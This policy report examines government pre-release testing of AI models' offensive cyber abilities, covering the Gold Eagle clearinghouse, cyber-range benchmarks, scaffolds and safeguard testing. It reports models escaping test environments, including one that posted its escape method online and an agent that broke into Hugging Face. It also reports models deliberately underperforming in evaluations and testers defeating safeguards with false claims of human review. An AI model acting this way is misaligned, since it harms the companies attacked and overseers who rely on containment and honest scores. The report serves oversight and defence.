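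After a flaw is found, an operator still needs a patch and a maintenance window for every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. CSIS is optimistic about AI-based defence in the long run, but warns of "severe vulnerability" until operators have fully adopted it. It also notes that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. These limits support giving operators and their suppliers a head start, although delaying release also keeps the model from defenders outside that group.

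### Who pays, and who gets the warning

A developer earns money from releasing a model but bears little of the cost if an attacker uses it against a hospital. The hospital pays for the recovery, and its patients may go without treatment. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The developer doesn't bear most of this harm, so it can test its model thoroughly and still accept a risk that the hospital would refuse.

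Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although nobody had ordered it to. It also published a long report on its tests, so infrastructure operators could see some results, but the report covered the model's general abilities. A water company could not learn from it whether its own remote-access software had a flaw.

Anthropic's restraint was also brief. It launched Fable 5 nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up even sooner. One company's caution can give operators some time, but how much depends partly on its competitors.

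Anthropic also chose who received the head start. Its initial list left out most central banks and governments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026). The company was also selling to the banks it was warning. That spring it announced a $1.5 billion joint venture with Wall Street firms and, a day later, launched AI agents for financial services. The warning may still have been correct, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want a tester that has none.

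After the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major US banks to a meeting to warn them about the risks. According to The Next Web, the main worry is that attackers could build a model with the same abilities, not that they would use Mythos itself. The International Monetary Fund also warned about AI-powered threats to the global banking system.

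The meeting shows that officials could pass on a warning within about a month without a formal testing mechanism. However, they warned the chiefs of major banks, which already had large security teams, and JPMorganChase had access to the model as a launch partner. The meeting did not directly help community banks, let alone rural hospitals and water utilities.

In December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how it uses AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026). Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that bank regulators were taking the threat seriously enough. A week earlier, an intruder had broken into the systems of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau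 that pursues financial crime.

### What the government can do with an early result

A pre-deployment evaluation shows what a model can do in general. To warn a hospital about a flaw in its patient-records program, somebody also has to run the model on that program, find the flaw and tell the maker. Early testing helps only if the testers or their partners start searching widely used software for flaws before the release.

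CISA can order repairs through Binding Operational Directives, but these apply only to civilian federal agencies. For everyone else, CSIS describes a patchwork of rules across 16 infrastructure sectors, with no single agency responsible for securing them. CSIS wants Congress to require operators to find and patch vulnerabilities, or at least give them strong incentives to do so. It also wants Congress to provide money for local utilities.

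Agencies may also have reasons to keep a flaw secret. CSIS notes that the national security community has occasionally kept zero-days for intelligence work. According to Microsoft, hackers stole the exploit used in WannaCry from the NSA, whose director now decides which AI models warrant government review. A formal testing mechanism would therefore need a rule on when testers must report the flaws they find.

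Even a prompt warning may not lead to a repair. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure expert who runs the consultancy Luta Security, writes that "vulnerabilities don't resolve just because someone has identified them." For example, some British hospitals received alerts before the WannaCry attack but did not patch their systems.

But an operator who can't patch can often do something simpler, such as disconnecting a device from the internet or switching off the faulty feature, so a useful warning includes that advice. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government."

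### The American clearinghouse

The United States now has a body that could send such warnings. In section 2(d) of the June order, published in the Federal Register, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. It has four main tasks:

- coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, so that different groups do not scan the same software;
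- find vulnerabilities and check that they are real;
- decide which ones to fix first and coordinate the repairs;
- distribute the patches.

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Vulnerability reports arrive through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software there analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled the disclosure of software flaws. A senior official said that engineers from industry and government would triage the reports and help fix the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

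Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the initiative mainly coordinates, and that the administration had not said who would run it day to day. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers.

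The Treasury has the leading role partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but some security experts object. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacks both the mission and the relationships for this work, while researchers and software makers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, said Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities, and the government should restore that agency's staff instead.

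The choice of lead agency could affect who gets help. The law firm K&L Gates sees signs in the Treasury's statements of an early emphasis on financial institutions (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Water utilities and hospitals depend more on CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle. But Geller reported in October that CISA has no part in the White House's newer AI security task force (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

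Money is another problem. The order makes its tasks subject to available appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center cannot afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for review, and attackers might have the same model by then.

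There is little public information about what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. Officials were still building a way to send details to operators without leaks. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear.

Some of the scepticism comes from people with competing products or projects. Chainguard has its own coordination project, Athena, and IBM and the Linux Foundation have launched others. Even so, Lorenc and Moussouris both thought Gold Eagle could be useful. The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were most supportive of using it to tell operators about patches. They doubted it would help much with scanning, because researchers around the world will keep searching whatever software they like.

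A central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would also attract attackers, and Moussouris calls it a "juicy target." The FinCEN intrusion is only indirect evidence of this danger, since vulnerability reports go through Carnegie Mellon, but it does not help the Treasury persuade companies to share their flaws. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says success depends on companies' trust.

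Companies also want legal protection when they share cyber threat information, and a 2015 law provides it. A senior official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed. A stopgap keeps the protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

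Gold Eagle is also separate from model testing. K&L Gates notes that it does not change the order's process for reviewing frontier models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA take part in both, so they could pass test results to the clearinghouse, but no public rule requires them to.

### A small water utility, with and without a month's notice

Suppose a town of 8,000 people gets its water from a utility with four employees and an IT contractor who visits once a week. The staff adjust the pumps from home through a common remote-access program. The program has a vulnerability that its developer doesn't know about but a new AI model could find. The pump controller is twenty years old, and its manufacturer no longer patches it.

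| Time | Without notice | With a month's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before release | The utility knows nothing about the model | Government testers see how well it finds flaws, and defenders start searching common remote-access programs |
| 14 days before | No change | The program's maker confirms the flaw and starts on a patch; the utility gets a warning to switch off remote access |
| Release day | Attackers and the program's maker start searching at the same time | Remote access is off, and the patch is ready |
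| 7 days after | An attacker has an exploit, but there is no patch | The contractor installs the patch and switches remote access back on |
| 60 days after | The contractor installs the patch, if nobody has attacked first | The old controller still has its own flaws |

With notice, the utility can switch off remote access before attackers have the model. This takes a few minutes and needs no patch, so even a utility with hardly any technical staff can act on the warning.

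But the schedule in the right-hand column is optimistic. Somebody has to search that program during the month, the maker has to write a patch in two weeks, and the contractor has to read the warning. If any of these steps fails, the utility may be no better off than without notice. The patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers other utilities that haven't installed it yet.

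The month's notice does not give the town a new controller or a full-time security employee. An attacker who has already stolen the staff's shared password can get in as soon as remote access is back on. The notice also does not help against someone who already has another model that can find the flaw. While remote access is off, an employee has to drive to the pumping station whenever the pumps need adjusting, including at night.

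## How offensive cyber capability is measured, and where the measurements mislead

Before government testers can give a water utility a month's notice, they have to find out whether a new model could break into one. They measure the model's offensive cyber capability, which is the extent to which it can find vulnerabilities, build exploits and complete an intrusion, alone or with a user. In November 2026, OpenAI's newest model took over a well-secured practice network in every attempt, but no security team was defending it.

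### What a model does alone and what it adds to a person

To test a model alone, testers give it a goal and some tools and record how far it gets. To measure how much it helps novices, they have two groups of people with little training try the same task, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. They can repeat the comparison with professionals to measure how much the model helps experts.

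All the AISI and CAISI scores below are for models working alone. These tests need no volunteers, so testers can rerun them on every new model, but the scores are an uneven guide to what people could do with the model. If a model can take over a network by itself, a novice only has to type in the goal. But an expert may gain a lot from a model that fails when working alone. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's practice attack, and a skilled person who got it past the step where it stalled might have completed the attack.

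Public evidence on experts' use of these models comes mainly from companies that had early access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected their accounts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. These accounts are the companies' own impressions, not controlled comparisons. There is even less public evidence on novices' use.

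### Isolated puzzles

The simplest test is a puzzle called capture the flag. Testers hide a short text, the flag, in a flawed program or website, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read the flag. AISI has 96 such narrow tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that 18 of the 70 suit someone technical with little security training, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit people with one to three years' experience, 19 suit those with three to ten, and eight require more than ten.

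A model's score is the share of its attempts that succeed. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at such tasks, according to the AI Security Institute. This result does not make the model equal to an expert, who also has to choose targets and keep an operation going for days.

Small gaps between models mean little. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results of 30 April, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI published two scores for Mythos Preview within a month, and they differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models. The 70-task version has eight expert tasks with five attempts at each, so a single extra success adds 2.5 percentage points.

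AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February AISI calculated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a fortieth of what it allows in its larger tests.

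The leading models have nearly saturated these puzzles, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. Epoch AI says this of Cybench, a public set of 40 competition puzzles. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of Irregular's 22 narrow challenges at least once. It averaged 100% in two of the three categories but 52% in evasion, or avoiding detection, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Attackers would need that skill most on monitored networks.

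### Known and planted flaws

Other tests give the model a description of a flaw and measure how well it can develop an exploit, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

In each task of the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a description of one of 1,507 past flaws and must produce an input that crashes the program. Frontier models can crash the program in some way more than 95% of the time, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated. Epoch AI also doubts some of the successes, because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described.

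ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is harder. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each of 16 stages on the way to running any code the attacker chooses. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an exploit, as Kimi K3 did in July when it scored 32%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so this benchmark can no longer rank the best models either.

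A third benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws, but its paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of them can lead to a full exploit, so a perfect model would score about 65%. ExploitGym also switches off standard security protections that ExploitBench leaves on, so a government can't compare scores on the two.

Past flaws are public, so a model tested on them may have read about the fixes during training. Testers can avoid this by planting new flaws in a program written for the test. But then they know that the program contains flaws and roughly how hard those are to find, which nobody knows about real software such as a hospital's records system.

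### Open search in real software

An open search gives the model a real product and a goal, such as reading protected data, without saying whether this is possible. This is closest to what Anthropic's researchers did in April, but the number of flaws found depends on how much the searchers spend. In June, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it could not rule out that earlier models would have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in code someone else has singled out is easier than finding it.

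Irregular's FrontierCyber gives every model the same 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the challenges Irregular labelled Elite, so this kind of test is far from saturated.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
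| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular set these levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and its predictions evidently do not match the actual difficulty for models. A threshold such as "can solve Hard challenges" would therefore be unreliable. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the product may contain no flaw that would let a model achieve the goal.

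In an evaluation Irregular carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database program and built an exploit that ran commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines damage to one part of the program. The attack would have needed a second flaw to work against an ordinary browser. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Nobody outside the two companies can check the list of challenges.

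### Intrusions on a practice network

A real break-in takes many steps across many machines, so testers imitate one in a cyber range, an isolated copy of a network. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The range's designers deliberately included a route through it, and the model may use up to 100 million tokens.

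AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. It imitates the office network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company as the name suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range took five months to build, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

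| Model | Results published | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| Two best closed models | July | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
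| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared that result with GPT-5.5's two in ten, but the fair conclusion was that both models could sometimes complete the task. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much firmer evidence, because the 95% interval then puts the true rate above about 74%.

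Low success rates aren't reassuring either, because attempts are cheap to repeat. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At the prices AISI quoted in July, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted run of 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50 was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest.

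The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April. That seems fair, because in April no model could reliably finish even a weakly defended network with a route built in.

But a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore good evidence of what they can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence of whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or human users, so the models had fewer places to attack but less to search.

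### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI reported Kimi K3's one complete takeover in their joint assessment, published on 23 July. CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. Because there were so few complete takeovers, the average step is a better way to compare the models than the number of takeovers.

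CAISI also rates models on a single scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would have ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's place on the scale is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the agencies could run.

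The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker using the public versions would face refusals and monitoring with the American models, but very little of either with Kimi K3. The gap in practice may therefore be smaller than the measured gap between 17 and 28.5 steps.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had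 launched Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November.

### Industrial equipment and live defenders

At least one public test has covered industrial control systems. AISI's Cooling Tower range imitates an industrial site, and Mythos Preview could not complete it in AISI's first tests. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment.

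Epoch AI notes that two versions of Mythos Preview were in use that spring. Some early benchmark results came from an internal version, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. AISI later reported that the stronger version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it by June. A model can therefore get through a simulated industrial network, but one range represents only a small sample of the equipment in power stations and waterworks, much of which is decades old.

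The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic security controls but no team watching them, so it doesn't measure whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access after someone noticed. These gaps probably matter a lot. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC finding from March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. GPT-6 Astra's flat score for evasion suggests that this weakness has lasted longer than others.

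AISI has come somewhat closer to testing models against a defended target. It ran several models against a test copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection tools and defences as the live version, and every model found problems worth fixing. A full test would also need human defenders working in shifts and allowed to disconnect machines, which is expensive to repeat for every new release. But a rural hospital has no such team at night, so a test without human defenders may be fairly realistic for the operators who are easiest to attack.

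### Why the score belongs to model, scaffold and test together

A model on its own only produces text. It needs software called a scaffold to attack a network, and every score above depends partly on that scaffold. Riegler and colleagues show how large the scaffold's effect on a score can be.

In one test, researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. They then built a pipeline around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The pipeline ran several copies of the model alongside conventional software that searched for risky patterns, fed prepared inputs to the program and detected memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop.

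The researchers then removed the handcrafted parts and ran the same model on the same program. This time the model had to produce inputs that crashed the program or point to the flawed lines.

| Setup | Flaws recovered |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts, judged by crashes | 0 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts, judged by the lines it cited | 2 of 9 |

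The model cited two lines correctly but named the right type of flaw for only one of them. In the full pipeline, conventional tools found seven of the nine flaws, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated something another component had already found. Someone who saw only the score of nine out of nine might have concluded that a tiny, free model was excellent at finding bugs.

The test's design also affects the score. In the last two rows, the same model scores zero or two on the same program, depending on what counts as a find. An early version of the pipeline scored a false 100% because it was reading the answers in the program's comments.

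The study used a single program, and the researchers revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws. They accept that the score of nine out of nine means little outside this setup, and base their argument on the gap between the two setups. They also did not try larger models, which is a bigger limitation for government testing. Anthropic's researchers got their results in April by giving Mythos Preview a program and a fairly simple request, so a frontier model clearly supplies much more of the ability itself.

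The scaffold still matters for strong models. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which compared scaffolds on 89 computer tasks using the same model. Success rates ranged from 20% to 80%. AgentFlow also improved its scaffold automatically, and with an open-weight model it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of them critical. That search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which is well beyond a hobbyist's budget but within that of a government or a large criminal group.

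When an agency reports that a model scored 30%, it should also report the scaffold, the token limit and what it counted as success, because two governments that made different choices could test the same model in good faith and put it on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Testing ability and testing safeguards

Testers measure a model's ability with its safeguards off, then test the safeguards separately by checking whether people can get harmful help with them on. AISI's Zero Energy results cover only ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with refusals and monitoring, and the company vets users who want fewer restrictions.

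Both results matter to a government because they inform different decisions. The ability result shows what people could do with the model if its safeguards failed, someone stole it, or its developer published the weights. The safeguards result shows how much of that ability an ordinary customer could reach on release day.

In a typical safeguards result, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own test attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a real improvement, but roughly one in twelve attempts on Astra still succeeded, and a determined user can try more than twelve times. The percentages also depend on which tricks OpenAI included, so they can't be compared with another company's figures.

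Automated scoring can overstate how often attacks on a model succeed, as another experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows. They had small models send 225 manipulative prompts each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for instructions on explosives, phishing and computer intrusion. A second AI model judged whether each prompt had worked. It rated 40% of the prompts to Claude as successful, but a researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often classified neatly organised refusals as cooperation. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9%, and the researcher confirmed harmful content in 45.8%.

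One person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide found some harm in Claude's answers too, at rates between 1.9% and 11.6%, but all three rated GPT-4o worse. Both models are now old, but the lesson about scoring probably still applies because testers continue to use AI judges to score thousands of answers.

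### Two errors and what they cost

A government that sets a threshold can overstate a model's danger or miss what the model can do. The Commerce Department may have overstated the danger in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic understood that the controls followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

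Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but testers could have checked the claim by giving the same code to those other models. Instead, the company shut off both models for every customer. The restriction ended on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. For almost three weeks, hospitals' software suppliers and other defenders lost two of the best tools for finding flaws. Companies may also be less willing to show their next model to an agency that raises false alarms.

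Anthropic has since drafted a scale that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result about as easily. This guards against the June problem, but as public models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak earns a lower score even though the hospital is in no less danger.

Testers can also underestimate a model through weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out the most it can do. The cause may be a poor scaffold, a small token allowance or refusals that hide an ability. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Testers may also have an older version than the one customers will get, as some did that spring. Riegler and colleagues add that models sometimes underperform on purpose during evaluations. A score is therefore a lower bound, because a model that fails at an attack in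 testing may still be capable of it.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below the company's top level for cyber risk, and the model failed every attempt on Zero Energy, although AISI said more time, tokens or different instructions might have changed that. Yet in July it had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A stronger model was working with it, so the break-in doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do alone. But real systems can also be easier to break into than a carefully built test range. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

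If a government misses an ability, the model is released without a review or a warning to operators. Nobody can correct that error once a model's weights are public, which justifies a lower threshold for open-weight models and more effort to elicit their abilities before release. A government can also set the threshold below the ability it fears, which leaves a margin for error but causes more false alarms. Outsiders can't tell whether the American threshold has such a margin, because the threshold is classified.

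OpenAI's published threshold rates a model "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models, while Irregular saw GPT-6 Astra fail against fully hardened targets. These findings can both be right, because AISI's results bear on the second condition and Irregular's mostly on the first. Nobody has fixed how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened" either, so the rating can depend on how testers interpret that word.

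### Test scores and real attacks

Scores did not translate directly into harm in 2026, which brought no wave of new kinds of attack. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding vulnerabilities at a surging rate but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses were new, and the attackers mostly combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones.

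Part of the gap comes from safeguards and from the time attackers need to adopt new tools. The tests also leave out many of the obstacles between breaking into a system and causing a disaster. To stop surgery at a hospital, for example, an attacker who has taken over its network still has to disable something the staff can't work around. The tests can also understate the risk, because testers impose limits that criminals don't. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened its controls on internet access after an incident in August. Zero Energy ran with no internet access.

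The attacks the NCSC describes need much less skill than Zero Energy. For a hospital with unpatched servers and nobody watching the network, a model's result on The Last Ones is more relevant than its result on Zero Energy.

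## The access, staff and secure facilities that government testers need

To run a new model on a practice network before release, a government needs the model, people who know how to get the most out of it, and a network the model can't escape. CAISI, the American testing body, can get unreleased models from five developers, but it has only about $10 million a year and no permanent head. Its British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times as much money, yet in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first.

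### The model and what its developer knows

A developer saves many versions of a model during training. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that outsiders testing a model before release typically work on one of these versions. If the developer keeps improving the model after the tests, the government may judge a weaker model than the one customers get. For instance, two versions of Claude Mythos Preview were in use last spring, and only the stronger one got through AISI's simulated industrial site. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating their most important tests on the final version, if the developer leaves them time.

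Testers also need two versions of the model, one with its safeguards reduced to show its full ability and one with them in place. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that testers in CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic could defeat the safeguards by claiming a person had already reviewed a request or by replacing some of its characters. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

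Testers with too little computing power have to stop a model while it is still making progress. Tests on practice networks have a modest computing cost. A typical successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so CAISI's annual budget would pay for nearly 60,000 such runs. Searching real software for flaws costs much more. Anthropic spent up to $20,000 searching the operating system OpenBSD, and fifty searches at that price would use a tenth of CAISI's budget.

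Testers can face limits on how they use a model that more money would not remove. In July, Kimi K3's hosting setup prevented AISI and CAISI from running some of their tests, and AISI planned to evaluate the model more fully after Moonshot had published the weights.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. Black-box access is enough to test whether a model can take over a practice network, but it does not show testers what the developer has already learned. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sealed computer and posted its method online. A government laboratory that did not know this might run the model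 behind barriers too weak to contain it.

Testers can also check the developer's own results. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers confirming the developer's evaluations one of the main jobs of an outside assessor. To do this, assessors need to see how the developer ran its tests.

### Staff, targets and security

Good testers know both how to break into networks and how to build scaffolds, and AI companies want to hire the same people. An agency without such testers will tend to underestimate what models can do. Some testers also need security clearance, because the American threshold for government review is classified. A tester without clearance could measure a model's abilities precisely and still not know whether they meet the threshold.

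Realistic targets go out of date quickly, as AISI found with Zero Energy. If an agency stops building new ones, every new model will soon get full marks.

The test targets also have to resemble the systems that infrastructure operators run. SecureWorld wrote in May that CAISI's testing focused largely on ordinary IT and would miss risks in industrial control systems. Without industrial targets, CAISI's results are less useful to a water utility than to a bank.

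An unreleased model is also worth stealing. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, list seven ways outside testing can endanger one. For example, a thief might copy the model's weights or use a tester's stolen password, or a tester might keep access after the test ends. The researchers recommend giving testers only the access a test requires, and only while the test lasts.

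Google supported the paper, which does not cover testing by government regulators. Its severity ratings come from expert workshops, not counts of real thefts. But a government laboratory would have to protect the same model, and developers who doubt that it can will probably hand over less.

Protecting a model from theft can conflict with isolating the test. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the test network needs a connection to them, and the model might use that connection to get out. If the government takes a copy into a sealed building, the model has no such connection, but thieves have a second place to steal it from. Even the NSA, which is used to guarding secrets, failed to stop hackers from stealing the exploit that WannaCry later used. For most hacking tests, a reasonable compromise is to leave the model with its developer and allow only text to pass between the model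 and the test network.

Testers must also be free to report bad news, first to the officials who decide what to do and then to the public, without details that would help an attacker. If the results stay secret, outside experts can't catch errors like the apparent false alarm over Anthropic's models in June, and hospitals and utilities can't tell how urgently they need to prepare.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars and shares the data with the public. Drivers can use that data to pick a safer car, but a hospital can't choose which model an attacker uses, so published AI test results help it only if they come early enough for it to strengthen its defences.

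### How tests reached real companies in mid-2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed within a few weeks of each other that their models had attacked real companies during tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that some of Anthropic's models had hacked into the systems of three companies. Anthropic had described the test environment as a simulation, but the environment had internet access, so the models could reach and attack real systems as part of the exercise.

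OpenAI's test failed in a different way. Its agent had to escape from the test environment before it could break into Hugging Face.

The two failures call for different precautions. Someone who did not build the test environment should check it for a route to the internet before the test starts, to prevent a failure like Anthropic's. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the model got past a barrier. Testers there needed a person watching who could stop the run. They also needed barriers built to withstand an attack by the model itself, and telling a model to stay inside the test network does not count as one.

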